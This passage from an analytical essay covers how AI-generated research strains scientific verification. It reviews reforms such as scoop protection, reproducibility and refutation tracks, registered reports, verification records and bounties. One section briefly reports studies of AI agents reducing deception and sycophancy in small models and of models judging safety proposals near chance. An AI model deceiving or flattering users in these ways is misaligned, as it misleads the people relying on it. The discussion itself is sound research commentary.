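Gusev and Bernal Neira ran agents on six areas of research, mostly in optimization and physical science. They supplied no scientific ideas and told the agents to make useful progress and not to stop. Within weeks the agents had written more than the two researchers expect to review in months. The part they have checked contains no major scientific error, so they can't dismiss the rest as noise. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

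You and colleagues turn the argument into a model of a conference. Let R be the number of claims that arrive and B the amount of checking the community can do. The pressure on verification is

Λ = R × C / B,

and the share of papers that get a proper check, q, is 1/Λ, or 1 if Λ is below 1. Reviewers judge the other papers by cheap signals such as benchmark gains and polish. The correlation between a paper's score and its true worth is then

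ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r),

where r compares how much the errors in those cheap judgments vary with how much true worth varies. Authors divide their effort between real work and polish. If a share e goes to real work, the payoff is

f(e) + (1 − q) γ (1 − e),

where f(e) is the return on real work and γ is how well polish pays when nobody checks.

Suppose reviewers can properly check 5,000 papers, r is 1, γ starts at 1, and f(e) = 2e − e², so each extra hour of real work adds a little less than the one before.

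| Situation | Papers properly checked | Correlation of score with true worth | Author's effort on real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 papers | 50% | 0.89 | 75% |
| 40,000 papers | 12.5% | 0.75 | 56% |
| 40,000 papers, and AI tools raise γ to 2.4 | 12.5% | 0.75 | 0% |

In the last two rows of the model's results, the conference's scores look equally trustworthy, but in the last row authors have stopped doing real work. You and colleagues conclude that a venue's good reputation is a poor guide to whether it can withstand a surge of AI-written papers.

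The fall to exactly zero comes partly from the shape of f. If the first hours of real work were worth much more than later ones, as with f(e) = √e, authors in the last row would still spend about 6% of their effort on real work, so the decline depends less on the shape of f than the fall to zero does. The model contains no race to be first, so a shortage of checking can arise without the priority rule, as it can in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery*. The collapse looks inevitable only while B stays fixed, and B won't stay fixed if AI systems can do the checking too.

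### Can AI supply the missing labor?

AI systems can already do some kinds of safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If this holds for larger models, a shortage of people matters less for safety problems on which researchers can score progress.

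The agents could work this way only because there was already a way to measure each failure. People still have to decide which failures to measure and notice when a better score doesn't mean a better model. This evaluation and verification work grows as the agents produce more solutions.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested one part of this judgment in *TASTE*, where a model chooses the better of two proposals for safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score between 40% and 60% in about 19 runs out of 20, so the best score is barely distinguishable from luck. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had just supplied the main ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm, scored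 below it.

These scores measure agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would turn out better. Judging a proposal is also harder than checking a finished claim, because the outcome isn't known yet. AI has done better on checks with clearer answers, such as the audit of Terminal-Bench, although people had to filter out the agents' false alarms. AI can therefore help check more work, especially where a question has a definite answer, but experts still have to confirm what it reports and judge which work is worth doing.

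### Can anyone enforce credit for human work?

If checking is the scarce task, it seems natural to credit people more for what they contribute and less for being first. Lovén argues that too few people will check results unless checking counts in hiring and research assessment. One objection is that nobody can enforce such a rule because nobody can see who did what.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires authors to disclose how they used AI. As Gasarch (2026) understands the rule in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, the disclosure doesn't affect whether reviewers accept the paper. Authors therefore have no reason to lie, but he can't see what the information is for. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects authors to word disclosures carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once departments use them to judge people.

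In David's account, the priority rule rewards results because employers can't observe scientists' effort but can easily see the date on a paper. This worked as long as a result was good evidence of the skill and effort behind it. AI has weakened that evidence, but rewarding human contribution directly brings back the problem of observing effort.

Fortnow approvingly quotes a group of theory faculty who suggest an alternative to disclosure. Departments would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and test how well the candidate understands them, for example in a talk at the blackboard. It is hard to fake understanding through an hour of questions. But the test takes expert time, so it is practical for a department's shortlist and not for a conference with thousands of authors.

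People can cheat to get credit for checking in the same way. When a checker finds an error, others can confirm it in minutes. But a report that everything is fine looks the same whether the checker worked for a month or just asked a chatbot. Unless checkers record what they did, as some reformers propose, a community can safely reward only the checks that find something wrong.

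## Proposed reforms and the evidence that they work

Some journals and conferences have reduced the reward for being first. Others have let researchers earn credit for checking existing work, and some funders and governments pay people to do neglected work regardless of how much credit it earns. Most of these reforms are recent, and the people running them have published much more about their rules than about their results.

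### Scoop protection at journals

In January 2018 *PLOS Biology* announced that it would consider a paper confirming or extending a rival's finding if the authors submitted it within six months of the rival's publication or preprint. Its editors argued in *The importance of being second* (2018) that readers can have more confidence in a finding that two groups reached in parallel. They preferred this "organic" replication to a deliberate repeat, which comes later and is often expensive. PLOS extended the policy to all its journals in 2020, according to its *Making strides in research reporting* (2021). The current wording of PLOS's *Complementary Research* requires authors to cite and discuss the paper that scooped them.

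Editors at eLife, another life-science journal, already worked in a similar way. In 2017, Marder wrote in *Scientific Publishing* that they would not penalize a manuscript because a similar paper had come out a few weeks or months earlier. In 2020, Eisen, Akhmanova and colleagues wrote in *Publishing in the time of COVID-19* that the same protection would apply when a rival had posted a preprint. This protection has mattered less since January 2023, when the journal stopped accepting or rejecting papers after peer review. According to eLife's *Review Process*, it now publishes every preprint it sends to reviewers, together with their reviews. A rival's paper can still hurt authors if it influences which preprints the editors send out.

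Scoop protection addresses the first step of the claim, and data on protein structures suggest that it targets the right cause. Hill and Stein traced most of the citation penalty for being scooped to which journal published the paper, so much of the penalty should disappear if all editors ignored a rival's short head start.

Kim and Corn (2018), in *Sometimes you're the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped*, describe an early case from both sides. Jacob Corn's laboratory in California had found that some of the guide RNAs that direct the gene-editing tool CRISPR trigger a cell's immune defenses. On February 21, 2018, with the paper written, he asked PLOS Biology whether it was interested. Two days later Jin-Soo Kim's laboratory in South Korea published the same core result. Corn assumed his paper would go unpublished, until the editor told him about the new policy. He submitted it on February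 26, and the journal published it that July. Kim was pleased, because a second paper would confirm his own and bring it more readers.

This was an easy case, though, because the protein teams that finished within a month of the winner lost no citations anyway. Teams that finish five months late are a harder case, and the only reported outcome for them is the editors' impression. PLOS's *The importance of being second*, which announced the wider policy, calls the editors' experience "exemplary" and the scooped papers thorough, but doesn't say how many there were or how readers received them.

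Some scientists worry that protection invites "me-too" research, because a study is easier once someone has published the answer. Corn replies that the policy favors studies that were nearly complete, since authors have only a few months and must talk to the editor first. That is a good answer for laboratory biology, where six months is rarely enough to complete a study from scratch, but it would be a poor one for machine learning, where a team can sometimes rerun an idea in days. Lab Manager's *Reforming the 'Scoop' System That Hurts Science* reports that, in the model by Tiokhin and colleagues, protection also led some scientists to stay on questions that others had already answered, so the community investigated fewer questions.

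A late confirmation may also be less independent than it looks. Corn ran no new experiments after reading Kim's paper because he wanted the confirmation to stay accidental, but the PLOS Biology editors hope that authors will use the six months to support and extend the first result. A team that works for five months knowing the published answer may stop when its data agree with that answer and keep looking when they don't.

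Scoop protection does little for deliberate replication, because most replicators start after reading the original paper and miss the protection window. Marder warned authors who repeat work from years or decades ago not to be surprised if reviewers find it less worthy of publication. Eisen and colleagues say that eLife does publish replications it regards as important, but under a separate policy that predates the change. The reform therefore adds some confirmations on crowded topics but hardly changes what a researcher can expect from repeating an old result.

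### Two months' grace at machine learning conferences

The large machine learning conferences protect scooped authors for a shorter time. Reviewers for the main track of NeurIPS (2026) could not reject a submission based on a comparison with work that appeared online after March 1, about nine weeks before the deadline. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* sets the limit at two months. ICLR also uses two months, but only for peer-reviewed papers. Its 2026 reviewers could not reject a submission for lacking a comparison with a paper available only on arXiv, however old.

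These windows protect authors less than they seem to, because authors usually send a rejected paper to the next conference. Suppose a team submits to ICML by its deadline of January 28, 2026, and a rival posts the same idea on February 10. ICML's reviewers can't hold the rival's preprint against the team. On April 30 ICML rejects the paper for some other reason, and the team submits it to NeurIPS by May 6. The rival's preprint now counts as earlier work because it appeared before March 1, even though the team finished first. If the team had posted its own preprint in January, it could prove its date to the person handling the submission, so authors still have a reason to publish early.

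ICLR's rule avoids this problem but makes copying easier to hide, since an author could take an idea from a preprint without acknowledging it. NeurIPS tries to prevent copying by treating any paper that influenced a submission as earlier work, whatever its date, and by giving extra scrutiny to submissions that closely resemble recent papers. But reviewers can rarely tell what an author has read.

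The NeurIPS organizers could use their existing records to measure the window's effect. They would find the most similar paper by another team for each submission, then compare submissions whose nearest rival appeared in the last two weeks of February with those whose nearest rival appeared in the first two weeks of March. The two groups should be much alike, except that reviewers may count the February rivals against a submission. If NeurIPS accepted the March group more often, the window protects researchers. If it accepted both equally often, reviewers either ignore the rule or don't much mind a paper being second. A third group whose rivals appeared months earlier would help to separate these explanations. According to the handbook, the program chairs run randomized experiments on reviewing every year, so this study would not be a great departure.

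### Room for audits at NeurIPS

Narrowing the gap in credit between the first and second scientists to publish a result does not help work that earns little credit for other reasons. Conferences have tried to raise that credit directly by giving some kinds of work their own track, with separate instructions for reviewers.

NeurIPS opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. Its founders argued that researchers had "not enough incentives" to publish such work at the conference, as Schaeffer and colleagues recall in *Position*. For 2026 NeurIPS renamed it the Evaluations & Datasets track and widened its scope to include audits, reproductions and stress tests of existing evaluations, as well as negative results. Papers don't have to introduce a new model or beat an earlier score. Accepted papers appear in the conference proceedings, and the organizers say they aim for reviewing as stringent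 as the main track's.

The audit of Terminal-Bench would fit this track well. An audit that found nothing wrong might still have trouble getting accepted, because the organizers want papers that deepen the field's understanding of evaluation. But its reviewers would at least regard an audit as a proper contribution.

The NeurIPS main track also has a category for negative results, with a harder test. The result must be surprising, in the sense that it contradicts a popular belief. The guidelines give the example of a proof that a linear classifier can't separate two groups divided by a curved boundary, which fails because readers already know this, even if the proof is rigorous and the fact important. ICML tells reviewers that new insight from evaluating existing methods is "equally valuable" to a new method. Both conferences thus make room for critics who overturn something, but a replicator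 who confirms a result still has no new insight to offer.

Many submissions to the renamed track would not prove that more people are doing audits, because the organizers expect it to take some papers that authors used to send to the main track. A fair count would include audits in both tracks before and after 2026 and compare their growth with that of the conference. Zong and Zhang (2026) report in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* that main-track submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. If the number of audits had only doubled over those years, their share would have fallen.

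### The reproducibility challenge joins the conference

Machine learning has had a dedicated venue for replication since 2018, when Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at ICLR. The University of Amsterdam built a course around it. In NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the organizers acknowledge that the field's usual standard of novelty does not easily reward replication studies, and they have tried several times to reward them better. They first published the reports in ReScience, a journal for reproductions, then moved in 2023 to Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a better-known journal that reviews papers year-round. Participants could also present posters at NeurIPS in 2022 and 2023 and attend a one-day meeting at Princeton in 2025. In 2026 the challenge became an official NeurIPS track, and participants will present their papers at the conference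 in Sydney between December 6 and 13.

Authors can't submit to the track directly. TMLR must first accept the paper and certify it as a reproducibility study, and a committee then briefly checks that it suits the track. The journal's reviewers therefore do most of the judging, without a conference deadline. This suits replication because finding and proving a serious flaw can take much longer than the few weeks conference reviewers have.

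NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* welcomes "rigorous confirmation of prior results" along with failures to reproduce. This is unusual, and it supports the kind of work whose credit the priority rule most directly reduces. However, the organizers write that the most insightful past entries tested a paper's claims in new settings or found something new, so a plain repeat may still be less likely to be accepted than an extension. The track is also limited to claims published since 2025, so a team that wanted to recheck a well-known older method such as Doc2Vec would have to publish elsewhere.

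The track's status is uncertain. The organizers describe it as an experiment, and its papers belong to TMLR's proceedings, not those of NeurIPS. A hiring committee that counts NeurIPS papers would therefore leave them out, but would include an audit from the Evaluations & Datasets track. A committee may also take any separate track's label as a sign that the work could not get in by the normal route. Even at a venue that invites reproducibility studies, reviewers may be unsympathetic. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a critic, Kirsch, who chose TMLR because it invites such studies and still had to push back hard against reviewers indifferent to the question.

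The track's eligibility rules offer a way to test whether it helps researchers' careers. Reproducibility papers that TMLR accepted before June 20, 2025 can't enter, so the test would compare the careers of researchers whose papers were accepted just before that date with those of researchers whose papers were accepted just after. The two groups should be similar. Some of the earlier group may have presented at Princeton, so the comparison would measure what NeurIPS adds to a smaller meeting. Comparing everyone who reproduced papers before the track opened with everyone who does so afterwards would be less fair, because a more prestigious track should attract stronger researchers, who would have found better jobs anyway.

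But it would need many papers. With 50 on each side, and a standard deviation of 1.2 in the natural logarithm of citation counts, the study would reliably detect only a near doubling of citations. The organizers might learn more from the students in Amsterdam, if the course continues. Those students reproduce a paper for a grade whether or not they publish it, so a rise in the share who submit their reports would show that the extra credit matters to them. The rise would also show how much checking already happens without reaching readers.

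### A track for refutations

In a position paper published at NeurIPS 2025, Schaeffer and his co-authors go further, proposing that the main conferences open a "Refutations and Critiques" track, probably starting with a pilot. They avoided the word "reproducibility" because a result can reproduce perfectly and still mislead. Their example is model collapse. Several well-cited papers, one of them in *Nature*, predicted that AI models would degrade quickly as they trained on text and images generated by earlier models. The prediction holds if each new model trains only on the previous model's output. But critics, some of whom also co-wrote the proposal, found little or no degradation when they trained models on a realistic mixture of real and generated data.

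A separate track would let organizers choose reviewers and rules to suit the work. Main-track reviewers often don't care about the paper being criticized, and occasionally have ties to it. Anonymous review is also awkward when the evidence includes a public exchange with the original authors. Most usefully, a conference could link each critique to the paper it criticizes, as journals do with corrections. Few articles that cite a psychology study also cite its replication, and links might help many more readers find replications.

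Schaeffer and colleagues accept that good critiques sometimes succeed already, but they regard these cases as exceptions. One example is the study by Agarwal and colleagues of progress in deep reinforcement learning, which was accepted at a leading conference and won an award. In contrast, Schaeffer commented publicly that an ICLR submission had deliberately left out contradictory evidence. The official handling the paper rejected it, but others overruled that decision and ICLR chose the paper for special recognition. This is Schaeffer's account, and the researchers who submitted the paper might describe the events differently, which is part of the argument for having someone independent judge such disputes.

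The proposed track would raise g, the chance that a failed replication gets published where it earns credit. If g rose from one in four to three in four in the earlier calculation, replication would become worthwhile when overturning a finding earned 2.2 times the credit of an ordinary paper, rather than 6.6 times. Far more published papers are famous enough for overturning them to earn that much. Replications that confirm a finding would still earn nothing, because the proposed criteria favor critiques that change what the field believes.

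The criteria would also exclude some of the complaints that motivated the proposal, because reviewers should reject submissions that only challenge attribution. Orabona's objection to the prize-winning ICML paper was mostly about attribution, although he added that earlier work had stronger guarantees. Arguments over who was first would probably stay on blogs and social media.

Opponents of the idea fear a stream of petty or hostile papers aimed at well-known researchers. Under the proposal, reviewers should demand rigorous, substantive and constructive criticism, and the original authors should have a chance to reply. These rules should keep out most nitpicking. But reviewers would also give more credit to critiques of influential papers, which gives attention-seekers another reason to target famous ones. Some of that attention would be worthwhile, because errors in famous papers affect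 more people.

Refutations can also be wrong. *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* proposed a defense against adversarial examples, and a group including a researcher named Zhang at first claimed that the defense did not work. They later found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. A track that publishes only refutations would collect errors like this. Suppose critics check 100 papers, of which 20 are wrong. If they catch 90% of the wrong papers and mistakenly refute 10% of the sound ones, they submit 18 correct refutations and 8 false ones, so almost a third of the submissions would discredit good work. If the original authors' replies exposed six of the eight false refutations, only one published refutation in ten would be false. Letting the authors reply matters a great deal in this example, although they also have the strongest motive to resist a correct criticism.

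### Accepting a study before anyone knows the result

When a journal approves the plan for a registered report, it promises to publish the results however they turn out. Tiokhin and Derex used this format for their guessing game. PLOS ONE publishes two articles for each study, a protocol describing research that has not begun and a later report of the findings. According to PLOS ONE's *Registered Reports*, about 200 journals already considered registered reports when PLOS ONE adopted the format. Behavioral scientists took it up early.

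Registered reports remove the penalty for an unexciting answer, which is much of Romero's complaint. A replication has the same chance of publication whether it succeeds or fails, so the replicator has no reason to hope for either result. Preparing the plan also takes time, and added preparation time slowed the decline of sample sizes in the simulation by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan. But editors still choose which plans to accept, and if they find replications dull, they can reject the plan instead of the paper.

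Machine learning researchers could object that the field moves too fast to wait for approval of a plan. The delay is a serious problem for a new method, because a rival may post it in the meantime, but a smaller one for replication, where nobody is racing and the original paper already determines most of the plan. A promise of publication would also help teams decide whether to spend a large computing budget on a study that may only confirm what people believe. Evaluating a particular model this way is harder, since the developer may have replaced the model before the reviewers finish.

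The number of journals that offer the format doesn't show that it draws people into checking. A better measure would be the share of submitted protocols that are replications, together with how often editors accept them compared with other protocols.

### Recording every check

All these reforms still require a checker to write a paper. Zong and Zhang propose a "Community Verification Layer" that would record much smaller pieces of work, such as testing one step of a proof or running an article's code. Researchers do this constantly when they read and teach, then discard the results. Each record would list the claim and version of the paper checked, the effort and any AI help involved, and the evidence. Other people could cite the record, and its author would get more credit for a deeper check.

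The proposal grades checks on a ladder:

| Level | What the checker does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Notes whom the work is relevant to |
| 1 | Explains its claims and assumptions |
| 2 | Checks one component, such as a proof step or a citation |
| 3 | Audits a substantial part of the proof, method or statistics |
| 4 | Runs the released code or inspects the data |
| 5 | Recreates the results with much the same data and procedure |
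| 6 | Tests the finding with independently generated evidence |
| 7 | Uses or extends the result successfully |

The ladder would make some reports of "no errors found" harder to fake, because a checker who claimed level 5 would have to supply the rerun. A level 3 record is easier to fake, because a careful reading leaves less evidence.

Zong and Zhang would also steer people toward neglected claims. Their illustrative score for matching a person to a task is proportional to

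(fit × uncertainty × value × neglectedness × independence × expected gain) / expected cost.

Suppose a researcher could either write another summary of a famous paper or make the first attempt to reproduce an obscure one. Fit and independence are the same for both. The summary scores 0.2 for uncertainty, 1 for value, 0.1 for neglectedness and 0.1 for expected gain. Multiplying these scores and dividing by the two hours it takes gives 0.001. The reproduction scores 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8 and takes 60 hours, which gives about 0.0022, so it ranks higher although it takes thirty times as long. If it took 130 hours, the summary would rank slightly higher. Errors in these guesses can therefore reverse the ranking, and Zong and Zhang want pilot projects to test how well the score predicts useful checks.

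Contributors would record their own judgment before seeing anyone else's, because experiments in other settings show that visible opinions can make people agree more without making them more accurate. The system would privately verify each contributor's identity but let them use a pseudonym in public. A student could then criticize a powerful professor safely, although it would be harder to use pseudonymous work to get a job.

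One objection is that a flood of AI-written papers could gain respectability just by having a page in the system, even one marked "unverified". Zong and Zhang reply that the system should admit papers freely but ration experts' attention, and state plainly when no qualified person has evaluated a paper. They also accept that the project would fail if it rewarded volume. That risk seems serious, because records are easier to count than to judge. The value of a citable record would also depend entirely on how hiring committees treated it, which the design alone can't show.

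### Paying for the work directly

A salary acts on the third step of the claim, the link between expected credit and what people choose to do. The best evidence that this works comes from the structural-genomics groups, whose funders paid for careful work on little-studied proteins. The nearest parallel in AI is the roughly 100 technical staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research. We don't know how many of them would have studied safety anyway. If most would have, the posts have added less than the headcount suggests.

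Salaried checkers could also discourage volunteers. In the example of the sixty researchers, credit alone led 10 people to check, when 20 would have been best. Suppose a funder hires 10 of the sixty as checkers, and they share the 20 units of credit for checking with anyone else who checks. The other 50 earn 2 units each from discovery. Anyone who left discovery to join the 10 staff would earn only 20/11, or about 1.8 units, so nobody volunteers and the total stays at 10. If the staff instead left the credit to others, perhaps by publishing under their institution's name, about 8 volunteers would still check, for a total of about 18.

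The real effect is probably milder, because salaried teams may do checks that volunteers never would, and their work may draw attention to checking in general. But funders should ask whether a new salaried position would add checks or pay for ones that would have happened anyway.

Dedicated replication teams can produce results, as Amgen's scientists and the large psychology project did. Amgen had a commercial reason to replicate studies, since a company loses money when it builds a drug program on a false finding. Few readers of the original studies saw the psychology project's replications, so funders of replication teams should probably budget for linking each result to the original study.

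Prizes are a cheap way to add credit, and the award to Agarwal and colleagues shows that judges will sometimes honor a critical study. But prizes can also reward claims that nobody has managed to test. A privacy method called InstaHide won second place in the Bell Labs Prize, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini complained that its creators had never defined "private", so no one could write a paper showing that it failed. Prizes also go to very few people, so a student can hardly plan a career around winning one.

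Bounties, which pay for a particular check, spread the money more widely. Zong and Zhang mention ResearchHub, an online platform that offers them. If a careful check takes $2,000 worth of time and one published claim in ten is wrong, a funder that pays only for errors must offer at least $20,000 for the average check to break even. A funder that pays only the first person to report an error brings back the priority rule and gives checkers a reason to race.

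A flat fee of $2,000 per check costs the same on average and also pays for checks that confirm the result, but a dishonest checker could collect it without doing the work. The funder could discourage this by including some papers with errors it already knows about and refusing to pay anyone who misses the obvious ones.

Grants matter most for work that researchers can't afford to do for credit alone. Many people write safety papers without funding meant for safety work, but the researcher who lost the grant for a $300,000 experiment couldn't do the work without it. Funders could therefore do more by paying for expensive studies and unpopular subjects than by funding more of the work that researchers already do for credit.

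Funders could also test whether their money changes what people do. A fellowship with a waitlist, such as MATS, could fill its last places by lottery among equally rated people on the waitlist, then compare what winners and losers are working on three years later. If most of the losers are doing safety research anyway, the stipend mainly saved the winners some time. If most of them have gone into capability work, the extra places achieve a lot for their cost.
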